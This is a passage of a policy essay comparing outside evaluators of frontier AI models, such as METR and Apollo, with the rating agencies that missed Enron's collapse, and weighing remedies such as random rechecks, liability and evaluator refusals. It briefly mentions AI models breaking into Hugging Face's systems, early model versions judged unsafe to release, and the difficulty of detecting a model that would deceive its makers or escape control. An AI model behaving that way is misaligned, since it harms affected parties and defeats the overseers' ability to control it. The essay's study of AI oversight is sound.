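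Companies also influence which version of a model an evaluator tests, and when. Apollo had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6, and Epoch tested a different version of o3 than OpenAI did. For its November study, METR used records and interviews. It neither requested nor received direct access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which was reasonable for a study of how fast research was moving. But a company may use a powerful model internally, where it could do harm, months before outsiders can test it. METR's Frontier Risk Report dealt with this better, because METR examined the most capable internal models at four companies during a set period instead of waiting for their release.

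### Is the arrangement good enough?

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show evaluators the private evidence and have them report their conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted after the November study that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

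Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the new access in September 2026 and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison badly misleading, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away. METR has no such authority, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Gyges is right about the legal position, but in practice expelling METR after such a public announcement would do Anthropic some harm, though probably less than losing its ratings would have done Enron.

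Other critics worry about evaluators who work in a company's offices every day. Chiodo told Krywko that these evaluators make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticize anyone. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Enron's history gives this worry some support, since Andersen's auditors had offices in Enron's building. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it's hard to see how they could have that access without getting to know the staff.

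They also distrust the right to redact. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. The November study partly supports her view, because Anthropic's own reason for the redactions was commercial, although METR could still publish its main conclusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

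METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in at least four reviews since October 2025. We would expect this from a captured evaluator, but also from an honest one if the risk really was low. METR's criticism of the evidence makes capture less likely. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use. The closest case so far was in 2025, when Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally. Anthropic published the advice, but only once it had a later version to release.

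Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that evaluators should be certifying companies' safety claims yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that these claims are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She would rather evaluators investigated particular questions and published as much of the evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and it would be easier to spot an evaluator that was too friendly to a company. Chanos could check Enron's arithmetic because its annual report was public. METR's November study fell well short of Cotra's standard, because Anthropic had redacted most of what an outside scientist would need to check it.

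## What happens when laws and markets rely on an AI evaluator's verdict?

So far, an outside evaluator's conclusions about an AI model have very little legal effect. Under the main American and European rules, the company chooses its own evaluator and mostly decides how to respond to unfavorable findings. There seems to be no public case of a private evaluator stopping a release. Legislators have considered giving more legal weight to passing an evaluation, which might lead evaluators to sell legal permission more than information. In the best experiment on this problem, auditors reported far more honestly once the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. But at Enron, it would probably have helped more if the rating agencies had refused to rate a company that withheld information.

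### What the current rules require

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page safety accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes its four layers. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the results.

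Under the clause quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside evaluator checks "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe. A monitoring system could pass that check and still miss the most dangerous behavior if nobody intended it to look for that behavior.

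In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. So a company may choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

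Trump called the safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce any of it.

The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A firm could even audit controls it had helped design. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if companies had to buy them, but Desai is right about the gap.

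California has focused more on regulating AI auditors than on requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to take steps by 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars anyone unregistered from conducting a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), this means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Studies that measure what a model can do, like METR's, may fall outside that definition.

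The official digest of SB 813, one of California's new AI laws, mentions no duty for an AI developer to hire an auditor and no penalty for one that fails an audit, according to the copy in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Other state laws would have to impose them, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now be audited.

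The European Union has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test its most powerful models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A company that couldn't find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

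The company makes that decision itself, but it has to report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. If a company breaks the act, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | White House accord | California's two laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company | Apparently the company | The company |
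| Who pays | Presumably the company | Apparently the company | Presumably the company |
| Who accredits | Nobody | A state agency | Nobody; the company applies the code's criteria |
| What a bad verdict triggers | A report to a board committee | No set consequence | The company must weigh it, and the AI Office can see it |

In all three columns, the company has at least as much control over its evaluator as Enron had over its rating agencies. *'Evaluators' are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as auditing on behalf of the companies that build the systems. But a rating gave Enron access to the bond market, whereas an AI company can sell its product without an evaluator's approval.

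### If a pass has legal value

An early version of California's SB 813 would have changed that. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, was looking for lawmakers in other states to introduce similar bills. The digest of the law that Newsom signed does not include this presumption.

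Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages and certification would reduce this by a quarter. The certificate is worth $50 million a year to the developer even if nobody learns anything from it. A strict certifier and a lenient one offer the same legal protection, but the lenient one is cheaper and less likely to refuse. Developers would tend to choose the lenient one unless the state revoked its license. This follows law professor Frank Partnoy's argument that the rating agencies sold issuers a regulatory license.

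The bill contained some protection against this. The certifiers' licenses would have expired after three years, whereas the SEC never required a rating agency to reapply for NRSRO status. The attorney general would also have written rules on conflicts of interest. But a regulator can enforce such rules only if it can tell a lenient certifier from a strict one, and that is hard when the harm is rare. A certifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a catastrophe.

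A good argument for giving a pass some legal value is that companies would otherwise have little reason to ask for an outside test. The six companies in the White House accord volunteered, but others may not. A presumption that a plaintiff can rebut is also much weaker than the rules that barred banks from buying junk bonds.

Legislators are still interested in the model. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article by Fathom in the Washington Examiner, a federal bill called the Great American AI Act builds on Fathom's idea of independent verification organizations. A bill published by the New York State Senate would let only state-accredited verifiers check AI developers' annual reports. The state would have to review its accreditation rules every year, partly to account for changes in the market for verifiers.

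Accreditation keeps out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it can also protect the ones who got in first. Only three agencies had NRSRO status in 2001, and Egan-Jones, which downgraded Enron before they did, had been trying to get it since 1998. An unregistered group in California will presumably still be able to publish its own tests of released models, just as Egan-Jones could publish ratings, but companies that rely on official audits will be free to ignore the results.

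OpenAI supported both California laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a patchwork of different standards. Companies that can easily afford an audit may not mind a rule that small competitors find expensive, though OpenAI's support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important harms from AI. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required employers to audit their AI hiring tools for bias. The law's narrow scope seems to have limited its effect. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. A company that expects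 a bad result can conclude that its tool is exempt.

### If a fail would stop a release

An evaluator who could stop a release might hesitate to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that three more months of work would remove the danger but cost the company $1 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the evaluator should fail the model. But an evaluator who passes it will look right 98 times out of 100. If the evaluator fails it, the company is certain to lose $1 billion and will blame the evaluator, who can never show what would have happened if the model had been released.

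The rating agencies had a better excuse for hesitating over Enron than an AI evaluator would have for hesitating over a model. A downgrade made Enron more likely to default, so a strict rating could partly cause the failure it predicted. A failing verdict doesn't make an AI model more dangerous, and a large company can usually survive a delay. An evaluator might still worry that a less careful competitor would release a similar model first, but that concern is about the industry rather than the model it was asked to test.

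No current rule gives a private evaluator or the federal government the power to approve or block a model's release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order that only lets national security agencies examine new models before release with the company's consent. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. If a federal test had changed a release, the public might not know.

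The closest case involving a private evaluator is still Apollo's 2025 advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, but its own testers had seen similar problems, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

Outside testers have been more successful at getting particular faults fixed. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that a US government testing center had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But these were government testers rather than private evaluators, and the repair they asked for was easy for OpenAI to make. Evaluators may find it much harder to persuade a company to hold back a finished model over a suspected fault.

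A verdict could also interfere with a company's financing. According to Duball's article, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for a public share sale. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report about three weeks after the press reported that warning, so it apparently wasn't afraid of upsetting the sale. But METR agreed that the risk was low, so we don't know whether it would have been as willing to publish the opposite conclusion.

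### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested some of the remedies for dependent auditors in a real market. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four changes:

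1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

The engineers also measured pollution at factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, a common measure of pollution, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

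Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest factories.

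This is much better evidence than any comparison of rating agencies, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. It is also a reason not to rely on reputation alone. Auditors under the old system needed a government license and could lose it, but most of their reports were useless for telling which factories were breaking the law.

The result might not carry over to AI for several reasons. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. An engineer can put a probe in a factory's chimney and get an accurate pollution reading the same day, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would try to deceive its makers. The factories cleaned up because a regulator would see the readings and could punish them, but under the White House accord, the reports go to the company's own directors.

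How much rechecking reveals also depends on the number of audits. Rechecking 20 percent of the audits of hundreds of factories gives a good idea of which auditors are lying. If each of the six companies in the accord had one audit a year, the same rate would mean rechecking about one audit a year.

Another difference is that the Gujarat auditors knew, or could easily have known, that their readings were false, while the agencies that rated Enron mostly believed what they published because they hadn't looked hard enough to learn otherwise. Better incentives might have made the agencies look harder, but the Gujarat experiment doesn't test that directly.

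### Would paying or choosing differently have saved Enron's ratings?

A fair test for each remedy is whether it would have led the agencies to lower or withdraw Enron's rating by the spring of 2001, when the company might still have had time to raise money.

Paying the agencies from a common pool would probably have failed this test. Enron's fees were small, and Egan-Jones, which investors paid, gave Enron the same rating as S&P in April 2001. A pool for AI evaluators would help somewhat when the evaluator is a consulting firm that hopes for more business. It would do little for METR, which takes no cash from AI companies but depends on them for access. A pool would therefore have to come with a requirement that AI companies give evaluators access.

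Assigning agencies at random would have made even less difference. All three large agencies rated Enron, so it didn't get its rating by finding the most generous one. Random assignment could have helped indirectly if it had regularly brought in new analysts. Ronald Barone covered Enron for S&P until early 2000 and then supervised his successor. An analyst new to Enron might have read footnote 16 with more suspicion, as Chanos did, but might also have understood less about energy trading.

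A more practical obstacle for AI is that there may be too few evaluators to choose from. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the team that built the model. If only two or three organizations can supply such a team, choosing among them by lottery changes little. A company could also more easily object that a randomly chosen evaluator might leak its secrets.

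Random rechecks look more promising. Suppose an independent team had reexamined a random 20 percent of each agency's ratings every year. It would have had a 49 percent chance of reexamining at least one of Enron's three ratings in a given year, and a 74 percent chance over two years. The team would not have found the disguised loans, but it could have seen in the agency's own files that Enron had refused to show its trading results, and it could have compared Enron's list of affiliates with the proxy statement.

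The outcome would have depended on who received the team's report. If only the agency had received it, the agency might have promised to improve, as many agencies do now after SEC examinations.

Rechecks suit some AI evaluations well. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with hacking, and get a similar result if the first team was honest and competent. Models also change quickly, so one check isn't enough. Desai mentions a new certificate for AI agents, from an accountants' association and a company called AIUC, that includes new tests every quarter. These help keep the evaluation up to date, but the same firm may do all the tests, so they don't protect against an evaluator that isn't independent.

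### Publication, liability and grades

The rating agencies already had a right to publish, so granting them one would not have changed anything at Enron. They issued press releases whenever they liked, and some of those from November 2001 were blunt. But they didn't disclose which information Enron had refused to give them. If each rating had come with the sentence "Enron has declined to show us its trading results," investors could have decided how much to trust the rating.

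The right to publish matters more for AI, because an evaluator working inside a company usually needs the company's consent to publish. Amodei's plan for evaluators at Anthropic includes this right, subject to redactions. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because some details would help criminals. A better rule might let the company remove details but never the evaluator's verdict or its description of what was removed. METR published both in its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

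The threat of liability might have made rating agencies examine Enron more carefully if the courts had punished carelessness. S&P would have had trouble explaining to a jury why its analysts hadn't read a public document that named Fastow's partnership, and an agency facing that question would probably have made somebody read it. But agencies can also respond to the threat of lawsuits by lowering every rating a little, as they seem to have done after 2010. Lowering Enron from BBB+ to BBB in the spring of 2001 would have left its rating almost as misleading.

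An AI evaluator with 35 employees couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and the threat of one large claim might lead it to stop evaluating. It would make more sense to hold evaluators liable for misdescribing their work, for example by claiming to have run tests they skipped. Developers are better targets for larger claims. Lawyers have already brought a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to want evaluators to report problems honestly before a release. The early version of SB 813 would have weakened that incentive for any developer with a certificate.

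The agencies rated Enron on a scale of about 20 grades rather than pass or fail, but laws and contracts attached severe consequences to falling below one of those grades. That threshold caused the trouble, so adding more grades would not have helped. It would have helped if an investor's obligations had increased a little with every notch, because an agency could then have lowered the rating in the spring without worrying that the next downgrade would be fatal to the company.

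A second grade, for the quality of the evidence, would have been more useful. An agency could have rated Enron "BBB+, on poor evidence", and cautious funds could have stayed away. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers can see from the level how much an auditor could have missed. METR gave both judgments in words in its October review of Anthropic, when it agreed that the risk was low but called the company's evidence far from adequate.

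Buyers and regulators may ignore the second grade. In 2001, investors could see for themselves that Enron's accounts were hard to understand, but most looked at the rating instead.

### Refusing to judge

The rating agencies already had the most promising remedy for Enron. When Enron wanted an upgrade in early 2000, Moody's could have withheld it, and even threatened to withdraw the rating, until it saw the company's trading results.

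Enron might have answered with invented figures, though more people inside the company would have had to take part in the lie. The threat would have worked better if all three agencies had made it. If Moody's alone had withdrawn its rating, Enron could have told its trading partners that S&P and Fitch were satisfied.

An AI evaluator's refusal has much less effect. When Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic released the model anyway. Under the EU code, a company that can't find an evaluator must take the added uncertainty into account but can go ahead if it still considers the risk acceptable. The code doesn't make clear whether a refusal by an evaluator who received too little information would count for more than a failure to find one.

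Legislators could give refusals more force by treating a missing verdict as a failing one. But evaluators might again hesitate to refuse, because a refusal would then stop a release. They would probably hesitate less if a refusal only paused the release until the company supplied the missing evidence. The company could end the delay itself, and the evaluator wouldn't have to claim that the model was dangerous. The pause would also have to remain in place if the company switched evaluators, or the company could look for one that asked fewer questions.
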